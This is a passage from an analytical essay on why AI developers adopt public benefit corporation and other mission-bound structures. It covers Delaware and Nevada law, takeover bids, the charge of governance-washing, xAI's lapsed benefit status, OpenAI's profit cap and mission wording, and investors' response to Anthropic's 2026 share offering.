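A judge won't try to work out whether the true figure is five points or three. The shareholder would probably lose before trial.

The shareholder would probably lose against a public benefit corporation (PBC) too. If the PBC were unlisted, he would also need to own $4 billion of its stock before he could sue over how its directors balanced profit against other interests. For this decision, then, the PBC form mostly makes an already weak lawsuit slightly weaker.

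The PBC form helps more if the directors want to be candid. Suppose they expect the delay to lower the probability of a disaster by one percentage point. That saves the shareholders an expected $400 million, but they still lose $1.6 billion on balance. A disaster would also do $500 billion of harm to other people, so the delay reduces the expected harm to them by $5 billion. If the directors of an ordinary company put these figures in their minutes, they would be recording that they knowingly spent shareholders' money to protect other people. A cautious lawyer would tell them to write about the company's reputation instead. The directors of a PBC can record their actual reason, which is valuable in a company that wants its staff to argue openly about danger.

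### A refused takeover bid

A year later, a larger competitor offers $280 billion in cash for the same developer, which the board's bankers value at $220 billion. The directors refuse because they believe the bidder would abandon most of the safety testing and make a disaster 20 percentage points more likely.

| | Delaying the model | Refusing the bid |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to shareholders | $2 billion | $60 billion |
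| Shareholders' gain from greater safety | $0.4 billion | None |
| Other people's gain from greater safety | $5 billion | $100 billion |

An ordinary board can usually connect safety to profit, since an accident hurts the company that causes it. In a cash sale, however, the selling shareholders gain nothing from greater safety, because the bidder's shareholders would bear the loss if the bidder later caused a disaster.

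The board of an ordinary corporation could still refuse the bid by claiming that the company would be worth more on its own. Courts often respect that judgment if the directors honestly hold it, but these directors don't believe it, and their own bankers disagree with it. The bidder can also offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders. To stop this, the board would need a poison pill, and a court would then apply the *Unocal* test.

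A shareholder could argue that the directors gave up $60 billion to protect other people, a kind of reason that failed in the craigslist case. He could ask the court to remove the pill, as it did in *City Capital v. Interco* (1988), where the bid posed only a mild threat to the shareholders' finances. His case would be stronger if the board had already decided to sell and preferred a safer buyer offering $250 billion. Under *Revlon*, the directors would then have to seek the best price for shareholders, however sincere they were about safety.

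If the developer is a PBC, the directors may openly weigh the $60 billion against the $100 billion, and the safer buyer's plans against its lower price. The shareholder can no longer win just by showing that the directors gave up money for the public's sake. He would have to plead that they never properly examined the bidder's plans, that they had a personal interest, or that no sensible person would have refused the bid.

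A challenger's best argument is that a director has a personal interest in the decision. A founder who runs the company may lose his job if it is sold, and the statute exempts only share ownership from counting as a conflict of interest. A court might also apply the *Unocal* test to a PBC's poison pill and require the directors to justify it. Few PBCs have faced similar challenges. Listed PBCs include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

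Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 gives some idea of the pressure on directors to accept a high bid. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis asks readers to suppose that Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square. Gadinis argues that refusing Musk would still have breached their fiduciary duties, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. "This is the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid," he said. He doesn't claim that the directors actually had such doubts, but his example shows why a developer's founders might care about corporate form long before anyone bids for their company.

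Directors who reject a bid may win in court and still be replaced, because shareholders who want to accept the bid can elect directors who agree with them. PBC status doesn't change who votes. At Anthropic, the founders' majority of the general vote makes it much harder for a bidder to get directors replaced.

### Permission to be careful, or careless

Anthropic spoke of "latitude" in 2023, but its *Form S-1* (2026) tells investors that the company is "required to balance" the three interests. Both descriptions are fair, because the statute imposes a duty that directors can satisfy so easily that it works mostly as a permission. Practical Law (2020), a guide for lawyers, contrasts this duty with those of ordinary directors.

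Suppose the board in the earlier example had released its model on time, earning an extra $2 billion and exposing other people to an expected $5 billion of additional harm. If the directors had read the safety report and thought the model's benefits justified the risk, section 365(b) would protect them just as well as it protects cautious directors. Owning a great deal of stock wouldn't by itself count against them.

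Broadly written purposes make a successful challenge even less likely. Practical Law advises companies to describe their public benefit generally, so that they won't have to amend the charter whenever their methods change. A company that feeds schoolchildren, for instance, should promise nutritious meals without specifying how it provides them. That advice is sensible for school meals, which outsiders can inspect more easily than they can check Anthropic's promise of "responsible development." A board could sincerely argue that releasing a risky model was responsible because it would keep a careful company ahead of careless ones.

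The directors of a Delaware PBC also assess how well it has promoted its public benefit, using objectives and standards they choose themselves. The company must report this assessment to its shareholders at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or let anyone else check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. Experts interviewed by Ortutay thought Anthropic had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

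Most shareholders who could sue a board for neglecting the mission will have profited from the neglect. A campaign group with a rich donor could now buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock and sue, which would have been very hard before the listing. But it would have to persuade a judge that no person of sound judgment would have approved the board's decision. That would be nearly impossible, because well-informed people disagree about almost every major AI release.

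Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Anthropic instead used the trust to give directors an incentive to use the legal room they have.

These are serious weaknesses in the PBC as a protection for the public, but they give much less reason to doubt that founders choose it for the legal room to put safety first. Founders who expect to be careful, and worry only that shareholders will punish them for it, don't need a law that forces them to be careful.

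### A cheap form with many uses

Founders can want legal room even if they don't expect to give in to temptation and have no one to impress. A founder who is certain of his own resolve may still worry about a lawsuit. A founder with no strong feelings about AI risk may also worry about one, and may like having more discretion and a lower risk of losing in court. Both would get the same protection at about the same small cost, so the choice of a mission-bound structure reveals very little about which kind of founder made it.

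Companies with no special fear of AI have also chosen to become public benefit corporations (PBCs). In 2020 Delaware made it easier for existing corporations to convert, partly by lowering the shareholder vote they needed. The software company Veeva Systems, which had gone public as an ordinary corporation in 2013, converted in 2021. By January 2022 the law firm Wilson Sonsini described a "dramatic shift in practice" over the previous two years. Anthropic became a PBC during this shift, with a law firm that knew the form well.

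The statute lets a company write into its charter that failing to balance the required interests is disloyal, or that an outsider must certify its progress. A founder who wanted only legal room would leave out both provisions. But a sincere founder might also leave out the first, because shareholders' interests are part of the balance. An investor could use the clause to accuse a cautious board of disloyalty, which is the danger the founder was trying to escape. Outside certification carries less of this risk, so accepting it is better evidence of sincerity.

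The desire to give directors legal room fits Anthropic's choice of corporate structure in 2021 well, since the company planned from the start to sell shares to outside investors. It can't explain why OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, because a charity has no shareholders to sue its directors. It fits OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization much better, because that gave investors ordinary stock in a company that still claimed a public mission. At xAI the motive must have been weak or absent, since the company dropped its benefit status even though keeping it would have required little more than an annual report.

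## The charge of governance-washing

A legal form that requires so little of a company also suits one that wants to look responsible without changing anything. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, calls AI developers' use of the public benefit corporation a "wildly successful form of ethics-washing."

### The critics' case

Marquis, a professor of management at Cambridge, argues roughly that a mission-bound structure lets an AI company make the decisions it would have made anyway, while a "veneer of accountability" helps it avoid closer oversight. In this argument, the purpose in the company's charter sounds noble but is too vague to forbid anything. OpenAI's is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a board could defend almost any product on those grounds. Delaware law also lets the company assess itself in private, and the people most likely to suffer from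 a dangerous product usually own no shares, so they can't sue over the mission.

De Brún and Satija make a similar charge against developers such as Anthropic and the chatbot maker Inflection AI. They call the public benefit corporation a "mirage of altruism" that helps technology companies avoid regulation and gain power. Gizmodo suspected a simpler, financial motive when it reported on xAI's benefit status. It complained that every AI startup had a "weird governance structure" for society's benefit, but nobody wanted to discuss how the structure affected the startup's finances.

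The critics could add that a company can quietly drop its structure and keep the reputation. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation, and the legal duty to the public that came with it, in May 2024. In July 2025 Marquis, a scholar who follows the subject closely, still listed xAI as a benefit corporation and blamed the form for failing to restrain it. He cited a polluting supercomputer in Memphis and a chatbot that praised Hitler, but both became news after xAI had given up the status, so neither is evidence of how well the form works.

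Marquis considers the form promising and wants to strengthen it. He would require measurable goals with deadlines, independent audits, and an ethics officer who could halt a product. These requirements would sometimes change a company's decisions, so fewer companies would adopt the form for show.

### From hotel towels to corporate charters

"Governance-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing," which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in a 1986 essay. He had noticed that a resort in Fiji asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. The request cut the resort's laundry bill while it was building more bungalows.

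Sociologists had already described the more general pattern. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations have many offices and procedures that contribute little to their work because outsiders expect them. A school with certified teachers and an approved curriculum can attract money and pupils even if nobody checks what the children learn. Following every official procedure would interfere with the work, so the organization doesn't follow them all in practice. Meyer and Rowan called this lasting gap between an organization's formal structure and what it does "decoupling". Organizations protect the gap by avoiding inspection, as when a hospital pays little attention to its own cure rates.

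Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. The staff may believe in the structure, and the founders may have adopted it because respectable organizations in their field have one. The Decoder and Gizmodo described xAI as following OpenAI and Anthropic, so its founder may have copied a form people had come to expect of an AI startup.

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, found the same pattern in share buybacks, in which a company returns money to shareholders by buying its own stock. Some large American companies announced buybacks they never carried out, and this was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board. If AI developers behave similarly, mission-bound structures deserve the most suspicion at companies with a dominant founder.

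### When the charge would be false

Governance-washing means advertising a governance structure as a safeguard when it has little effect on decisions. Critics sometimes apply the word to any structure that disappoints them, but it explains nothing when used that broadly. The charge holds only if the company publicizes the structure, the structure places little burden on the company, and the company's important decisions are the same as they would have been without it. The resort's towel request meets all three conditions. A company that accepts a heavy burden for a useless structure has probably made a mistake, and a company that keeps its structure secret isn't using it to mislead anyone.

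The effect on decisions is the hardest condition to judge, because a safeguard against rare dangers has nothing to do most of the time. Suppose a working structure would change one important decision in 20. The chance that it changes none of the first five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. An observer who began by thinking the structure equally likely to be working or empty should then put the chance that it is empty at

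1 ÷ (1 + 0.77) ≈ 56 percent.

After 50 decisions with no effect, he should be about 93 percent sure. Outsiders see only a few of an AI company's important decisions, so a year or two with no visible effect should barely change their minds.

### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

xAI comes closest to meeting all three conditions. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal, shows that the company formed as an ordinary corporation on March 9, 2023 and had filed no amendment by April 14. The Future of Life Institute dates its change to a benefit corporation to that April, so it must have come in the second half of the month.

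The new status required very little of xAI. Nevada's benefit corporation law, the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), requires every benefit corporation to pursue a "general public benefit," defined as a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole. xAI's charter states its purpose in almost the same words. A company may add a specific purpose, such as developing AI safely, but the press reports on xAI's charter mention none.

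Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must consider its workers, customers, the environment and the communities where it has facilities. They don't have to give any of these priority unless the company has said that it will. If xAI had remained a benefit corporation, its directors would have had to consider the neighbors of the Memphis supercomputer, but they could still have built it. Directors owe no damages if the company fails to pursue its public benefit. With few exceptions, only the company itself, a director, or a shareholder with at least 2 percent of a class of shares can sue over such a failure.

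The main burden is a yearly report, which the company must send to its shareholders and post on its website, though it may leave out confidential financial information. The report must describe what the company did for the public and what hindered it, and assess the company's social and environmental performance against a standard developed by an independent body. The board must also state whether the company failed in its purpose. The company applies the standard itself and nobody has to audit the result, although The Decoder reported that an outsider would assess xAI's compliance every year.

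Nevada normally gives companies 120 days after the end of their fiscal year to deliver this report. If xAI's fiscal year followed the calendar year, its first report was due at the end of April 2024. The company gave up its status in May. The Future of Life Institute quotes the reporting rule in its account of xAI but mentions no report or explanation from the company, so it is unclear whether xAI ever complied.

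To give up its benefit corporation status, xAI needed the approval of two-thirds of the votes in every class of its shares, including any that normally carried no vote. That is a real obstacle when owners are divided, but a small one for a founder whose investors agree with him. Shareholders who object to a company becoming a benefit corporation can demand that it buy their shares, but the chapter gives no such right to those who object to it giving up that status. The chapter also doesn't require the company to announce the change, beyond amending its charter. The shoe company Allbirds has been more open. According to Katie Couric Media's *Companies Are Hyping AI the Same Way They Talked Up Sustainability*, it announced a move into AI in April 2026 and intends to drop its old name and its public benefit status.

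xAI went on using the title after it had lost the right to it. On November 14, 2024, Musk, xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, filed their *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) against OpenAI. They described xAI as a public benefit corporation that had joined the lawsuit partly so that AI development would proceed "in a safe and responsible manner." In the same document they accused OpenAI of lying to donors, regulators and the public in its change from a charity to a business. Musk verified the facts under penalty of perjury and gave his position as xAI's chief executive as one source of his knowledge. He swore only to the best of that knowledge, however, and he may have overlooked a few words about xAI in a filing of 107 pages.

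The *Second Amended Complaint* of May 22, 2025 repeated the description. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge had limited what the plaintiffs could rewrite and, according to a footnote, they left most of the text alone. They could still have told her about the mistake.

Almost nobody noticed that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation until the news came out on August 25, 2025. OpenAI (2025) had reason to embarrass xAI, yet it too called the company a public benefit corporation in its April counterclaims, and Fortune (2025) did the same in May. Three days after the news, in a lawsuit against a former engineer, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) called the company simply "a Nevada corporation," which may have been an unannounced correction.

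The structure was cheap, and no known decision at xAI depended on it, although one year is a short time to judge by. The publicity condition is doubtful, because xAI does not seem to have promoted its status in 2023. Journalists found it in a state filing after the company launched its chatbot Grok that November, at least six months after the change. The company made its most prominent use of the status in court, after the status had ended. Governance-washing therefore describes xAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 well, but it is a weaker explanation of why Musk chose the form in 2023, since a founder who wants a structure for its publicity usually publicizes it.

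### OpenAI's shrinking mission statement

Critics of OpenAI have pointed to a change in how it words its mission. As a charity, OpenAI has to describe its mission in a tax return every year, and the Internal Revenue Service can use the description to judge whether it should keep its tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 through 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*.

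| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the promise to share plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI and deploy safe AI |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
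| 2024 | Cuts everything except a new sentence: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The word "safely" had appeared in only two earlier filings, those for 2022 and 2023, not in all of them as Fortune (2026) reported. But every earlier version had mentioned safe AI, so the 2024 statement was the first to leave safety out altogether.

Altman signed OpenAI's 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which contains the long statement, in November 2024. He signed the 2024 return, which contains the short one, on November 17, 2025, less than three weeks after the recapitalization. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University who noticed the deletion, connects it to OpenAI's growing focus on profit.

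The connection is plausible, but the missing word is weak evidence for it. OpenAI took the new sentence from its 2018 Charter, and a page later the same tax return still describes the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity." When the recapitalization closed that October, Delaware's attorney general said in Delaware News (2025) that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security." That commitment probably matters more than the wording of a tax return, because the attorney general can go to court over it.

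The deleted phrase about financial return is more revealing, because OpenAI had just given its investors ordinary shares and could hardly go on describing itself as unconstrained by a need to earn them money. But deleting an outdated claim is nearly the opposite of governance-washing, since a company that wanted unearned trust would have kept it. Critics have a stronger case that OpenAI waited too long. The company took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and kept the phrase in its tax returns for that year and the next four. The phrase may have been true of the charity, but it was a poor description of the business the charity controlled.

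### Sincere failures and useful hypocrisy

OpenAI's nonprofit had real power over the company, although it reported two employees and no spending on salaries for 2023. Its directors briefly removed Altman as chief executive that November, and the structure later led to nearly a year of negotiations with two attorneys general. A founder who wanted a structure only for show could have chosen a much less burdensome one, such as a Nevada benefit corporation. Whether Anthropic's trust is as powerless as some critics suspect depends on its terms and on how the trustees use them.

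A bad outcome also doesn't prove bad faith at the start. A founder who meant his promise and later found it too expensive may do what a cynic planned from the beginning. The way he leaves the structure can help tell them apart. Someone who has honestly changed his mind has a reason to explain himself, while a cynic would rather stay quiet and keep the reputation the promise gave him. xAI's silence about its exit is therefore stronger evidence of bad faith than the exit itself.

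Even an insincere promise can have good effects. Elster argued in *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998) that hypocrisy can be a "civilizing force." A person who wants something for selfish reasons usually has to defend it in public with unselfish ones. If he drops those reasons as soon as they stop suiting him, his audience will see through him, so he sometimes has to act on them. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that when a company announces ideals it doesn't yet meet, it gives its employees and critics a standard to hold it to, and may improve as a result. If companies could describe only what they already do, they would have less reason to aim higher.

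OpenAI's history gives this argument some support. According to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose. Ten years later, the open letter against its restructuring echoed that wording in its title, *Not for Private Gain*, and the founders' successors had to answer for the commitment regardless of what the founders had meant by it.

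Musk also had to answer for his own words at the 2026 trial, where he presented himself as a defender of OpenAI's original mission. He tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the case, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Piedmont Exedra reports that OpenAI's lawyer also had him testify that xAI was a for-profit business. But public promises don't guarantee a remedy, and *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost the case.

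Elster's mechanism also requires an audience that knows about the promise and notices when someone breaks it. OpenAI had made its promises publicly, to donors, researchers and senators, and as a charity it answered to officials who could enforce them. xAI's promise was vague, hardly anyone could enforce it, and for more than a year hardly anyone knew that it had ended.

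## Why investors accept the constraints

Hardly anyone noticed when xAI gave up its public purpose, but investors pay lawyers to read a company's charter before buying shares. OpenAI's first investors knew that it had capped their profits, and those who bought Anthropic's shares in 2026 knew that a trust chose most of its directors. Both groups accepted these constraints, even though most of the investors wanted a large return.

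Investors' reasons for accepting the constraints also help show whether the founders have sacrificed anything. Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that an owner who sells shares usually pays for whatever he later does at the buyers' expense, because they expect it and offer less. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million if its founders ran it purely for profit, and $90 million under a strict safety rule. Informed buyers will pay $9 million for a tenth of it instead of $10 million, so the founders bear the cost of the rule. Founders who accept the lower price have made a financial sacrifice. If the price doesn't fall, the buyers may think the rule will never matter, or they may have some reason to like it.

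### What a profit cap costs

OpenAI's original cap of 100 times the investment sounds too high to matter. But suppose an investor sees a 99 percent chance of a fivefold return and a 1 percent chance of a 300-fold return. His expected multiple is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 300 = 7.95.

A cap at 100-fold reduces it to

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95.

The investor loses a quarter of his expected return, although the cap affects only one outcome in a hundred. The loss depends heavily on how likely he thinks extreme success is.

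| Chance of a 300-fold return | Expected multiple, no cap | Expected multiple, capped at 100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.30 | 5.10 | 4% |
| 1% | 7.95 | 5.95 | 25% |
| 5% | 19.75 | 9.75 | 51% |

Most startups return far less than five times the investment. If the investor expected only to double his money in the ordinary case, a cap that affected the same 1 percent chance would cost him 40 percent of the investment's expected value, because more of that value would come from the rare success. This helps explain why venture funds almost never accept a cap.

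An investor could ask for cheaper shares to make up for the cap. To get back to a return of 7.95 times his investment, he would need a discount of about 29 percent. This is more than the quarter he lost because the discount raises only his ordinary return, from 5 to about 7, while the cap still limits his best return to 100 times whatever he paid.

The cap would therefore have been easiest to accept for investors who doubted OpenAI's forecasts. An investor who thought AGI was science fiction would have expected to give up almost nothing. People at OpenAI who expected AGI to earn trillions would have thought the cap gave the nonprofit something very valuable.

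### OpenAI's warning and its investors' demands

OpenAI put an unusual warning in the operating agreement of its capped-profit company. Investors could lose everything, the company might never make a profit, and its duty to the mission came before any duty to earn one. OpenAI advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation," because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The warning might reflect the founders' sincere beliefs, but it might also be a legal precaution, since investors who had read it would find it hard to claim later that the company misled them.

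Investors learned from Altman's dismissal and quick return in November 2023 that the nonprofit's power was real but that they could resist it. Stokel-Walker attributes Altman's return partly to huge pressure from investors.

The next investors behaved much less like donors. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters had reported a month earlier that the valuation depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap, and investors could reportedly reclaim their money if it failed to restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, but disclosed that the sum could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. In an explanation published between the two rounds, OpenAI said that investors on this scale needed "conventional equity and less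 structural bespokeness."

OpenAI's original cap of 100 times the investment would have placed almost no limit on the returns of 2024 investors, since the company would have had to be worth $15.7 trillion for them to reach it. But OpenAI had reportedly set lower caps for later investors, and a capped claim on profits is awkward to sell on a stock exchange.

The nonprofit kept control in the end, but investors received ordinary shares, and SoftBank completed its investment that December. SoftBank was apparently willing to let the nonprofit appoint the directors as long as it no longer took the profits above a cap. SoftBank may also have judged, after Altman's quick return, that the nonprofit would be slow to use its power again.

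Investors who expected to renegotiate the original terms would have found them much less forbidding. In the first cap example, an investor who saw a 50% chance that OpenAI would drop the cap before it mattered would expect a multiple of 6.95, which halves the cap's expected cost. It is unclear whether the investors of 2019 reasoned this way, but those of 2024 and 2025 did not treat the structure as permanent.

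### Strong founders and quiet guardians

Investors may accept constraints they dislike because few people have led the development of a top AI model. Anyone who wants a stake in a company founded by such people has to accept the founders' terms, at least while the founders can do without that investor's money.

Anthropic's founders were in that position in 2026. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In August it was preparing to give the founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking existing shareholders to approve the change. These shareholders had little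 to gain from giving up votes except the continued goodwill of the people who made their shares valuable.

Investors have made similar concessions to founders who made no commitment to a public mission. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, and Snap sold the public non-voting shares in 2017. Bargaining power can therefore explain why investors accept a mission-bound structure, but founders who only wanted to stay in charge could use the same power to keep control.

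Investors may also think the people guarding the mission will rarely get in their way. Suppose a fund manager sees a 10 percent chance that Anthropic's trust will one day cause the company to give up 30 percent of its value. The expected cost is 3 percent, or about $2.50 on an $83 share. His other worries are much larger. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion that spring required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. If margins fell below 35 percent, the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less.

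The manager's 10 percent is a guess, because he has very few cases to learn from. Reporting on *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, Fortune (2026) said that only three for-profit businesses have ever had mission guardians who could override investors. Ben & Jerry's is one of them. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, which caused Unilever serious political trouble and led to a lawsuit between the two. OpenAI is another of the three, and its board dismissed the chief executive. Guardians have therefore acted in at least two of the three cases, so the small record gives investors little reason to assume that guardians will stay quiet.

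### Cautious customers and generous investors

Investors lose nothing from a mission if it brings in enough business. A bank or hospital that fears an embarrassing AI failure may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believe safety and commercial success go together, and that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads commercially.

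On its investor website, Anthropic introduced itself as a public benefit corporation, then reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion and more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in a year. Its video for investors included chapters on a drugmaker, an insurer and a consulting firm.

But these customers may have come for the product, so the argument from customers gives investors a decent reason to back a careful company but a weak reason to welcome a trust. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same businesses without any mission-bound structure. Anthropic's growth slowed when its models lost ground to competitors in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz thinks the two were connected. A hospital that wants a reliable chatbot has little reason to care who elects the supplier's directors. A reputation for caution can also drive customers away, as Anthropic's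 dispute with the Pentagon showed.

Some investors will give up part of their return for a cause. Brad Barber, Adair Morse and Ayako Yasuda (2021), in *Impact Investing*, compared ordinary venture capital funds with funds that also pursue a social or environmental goal. The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points less a year. The economists estimated from investors' choices among funds that the investors had knowingly accepted 2.5 to 3.7 points less. Foundations, development organizations and public pension funds were among the most willing to accept lower returns, while investors legally restricted from doing so were among the least willing.

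A few percentage points of annual return add up over time. A fund that earns 15 percent a year turns $1 into about $4 over ten years, while one that earns 12 percent turns it into $3.10, or 23 percent less. An investor who accepts that gap gives up nearly as much as the one who accepted the profit cap in the first example.

Tallinn and Moskovitz are clear examples of impact investors, having funded work on AI risk long before they bought shares in Anthropic. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, an early investor in OpenAI's capped-profit arm, is probably another. Such investors were very important at the start. But Anthropic's first round raised $124 million, about a thousandth of what the company and its selling shareholders collected in November 2026, and there are too few impact investors to account for the rest.

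### Anthropic's offering of November 2026

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its marketed range of $70 to $78. It also raised the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million, according to Krudy (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy more, which raised the public offering from about $81 billion to $93.5 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC had bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

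Anthropic's two largest partners, Amazon and Google, hold their entire stakes in Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as the public's Class A shares but generally no vote. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They had paid roughly $51 billion for these stakes, which were worth about $308 billion at the offering price.

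Amazon and Google need a vote less than most shareholders do, because they also earn money from Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud marketplaces. Those sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. If Anthropic's directors sacrificed some profit for safety, its suppliers would still collect their payments as long as the company could afford them.

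Suppliers have other protections. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points to contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He adds that these rights aren't evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

A vote might be a nuisance to investors, since shares without votes may make their stakes look less like a takeover. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into investors' partnerships with AI developers when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, still thinks the stakes create deep conflicts of interest. Amazon holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.6 percent, but an ownership limit stops it from converting them all, and Amazon chose not to waive the limit for the offering.

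The $26 billion private sale is weaker evidence of investor enthusiasm than its size suggests. Zinner found that Google's purchase of about $10 billion and AMD's of $2.5 billion counted toward financing they had already promised, so nearly half of the money came from existing commitments that the companies paid ahead of schedule.

### What Anthropic told the buyers

On the cover of its October registration statement, Anthropic warned of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and called itself a "controlled company," Nasdaq's term for a company in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. The statement also included a set of risk factors that dealt only with governance. In the final prospectus, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were its investors, customers, distributors and competitors at once, and that the conflicts this created were hard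 to foresee or prevent.

The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) reported that they included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

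Anthropic also asked buyers "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms," according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). This request loosely resembles OpenAI's advice about donations but is much milder. Anthropic asked its shareholders for something more definite as well. It has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, Ortutay reports, which would be worth about $75 billion at the offering price. Any new shares Anthropic issues for the fund would reduce every other owner's percentage stake.

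### Looking for a discount

Ortutay notes that shareholders don't generally prefer public benefit corporations, because the form gives more power to the board. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that the form might lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock.

The shares did not sell at an obvious discount. Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, the price was above the range, and the stock closed at $88.91 on its second day. The skeptics Krudy quotes had other complaints. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald found the valuation "too rich" given how little anyone knew about the market's size and Anthropic's defenses against competitors.

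Over the summer, investors expected Anthropic to be valued at $2 trillion, but it was valued at $1.5 trillion. Some of the $500 billion difference could be a discount for the structure. But there are simpler explanations, since the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 13 percent since early October and Anthropic's growth had slowed. Measuring a discount properly would require a company with the same models and customers but an ordinary board. OpenAI doesn't qualify because it is also a public benefit corporation. SpaceX, which now owns xAI and went public in June at $1.77 trillion, is a poor comparison because its valuation includes a rocket business.

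Heavy demand isn't evidence of what buyers thought of the mission. Three fund managers might all buy at $83 on the day of the sale for different reasons. One expects the trust never to matter and values a share at $90. Another thinks a share is worth $80 as an investment, but would pay $5 more to support a responsible company. The third would value it at $95 under an ordinary board, but takes off $5 because he dislikes the structure. The banks' order book would look the same if all three had agreed.

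The order book also overstates demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want. Axios expected most institutions to treat the shares as a stake in the whole AI industry, and a manager who buys for that reason may not have studied Anthropic's charter closely.

Investors who paid for the mission can do little to protect it. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement must hold at least 10 percent of certain votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. A stake that large would cost tens of billions of dollars. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado quoted in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026), thinks investors can only decide whether to trust the founders and trustees to balance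 society's interests.

The share price will be better evidence of why investors accepted the constraints when the mission visibly costs them money. If Anthropic withheld a finished model that would have earned it $20 billion, an investor who had expected the trust never to matter would have a reason to sell. One who had paid extra for a responsible company would not have that reason, because the company would be acting as he had hoped.

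## Where the explanations disagree and how to test them

We can't tell from a share price what each buyer thought of Anthropic's mission, or from a charter what the founders thought of it. Two people could start AI companies with identical charters for different reasons. One might fear that money will corrupt him, while the other has calculated that the charter will save him more in salaries than it costs in legal fees, and their companies might still look the same for years.

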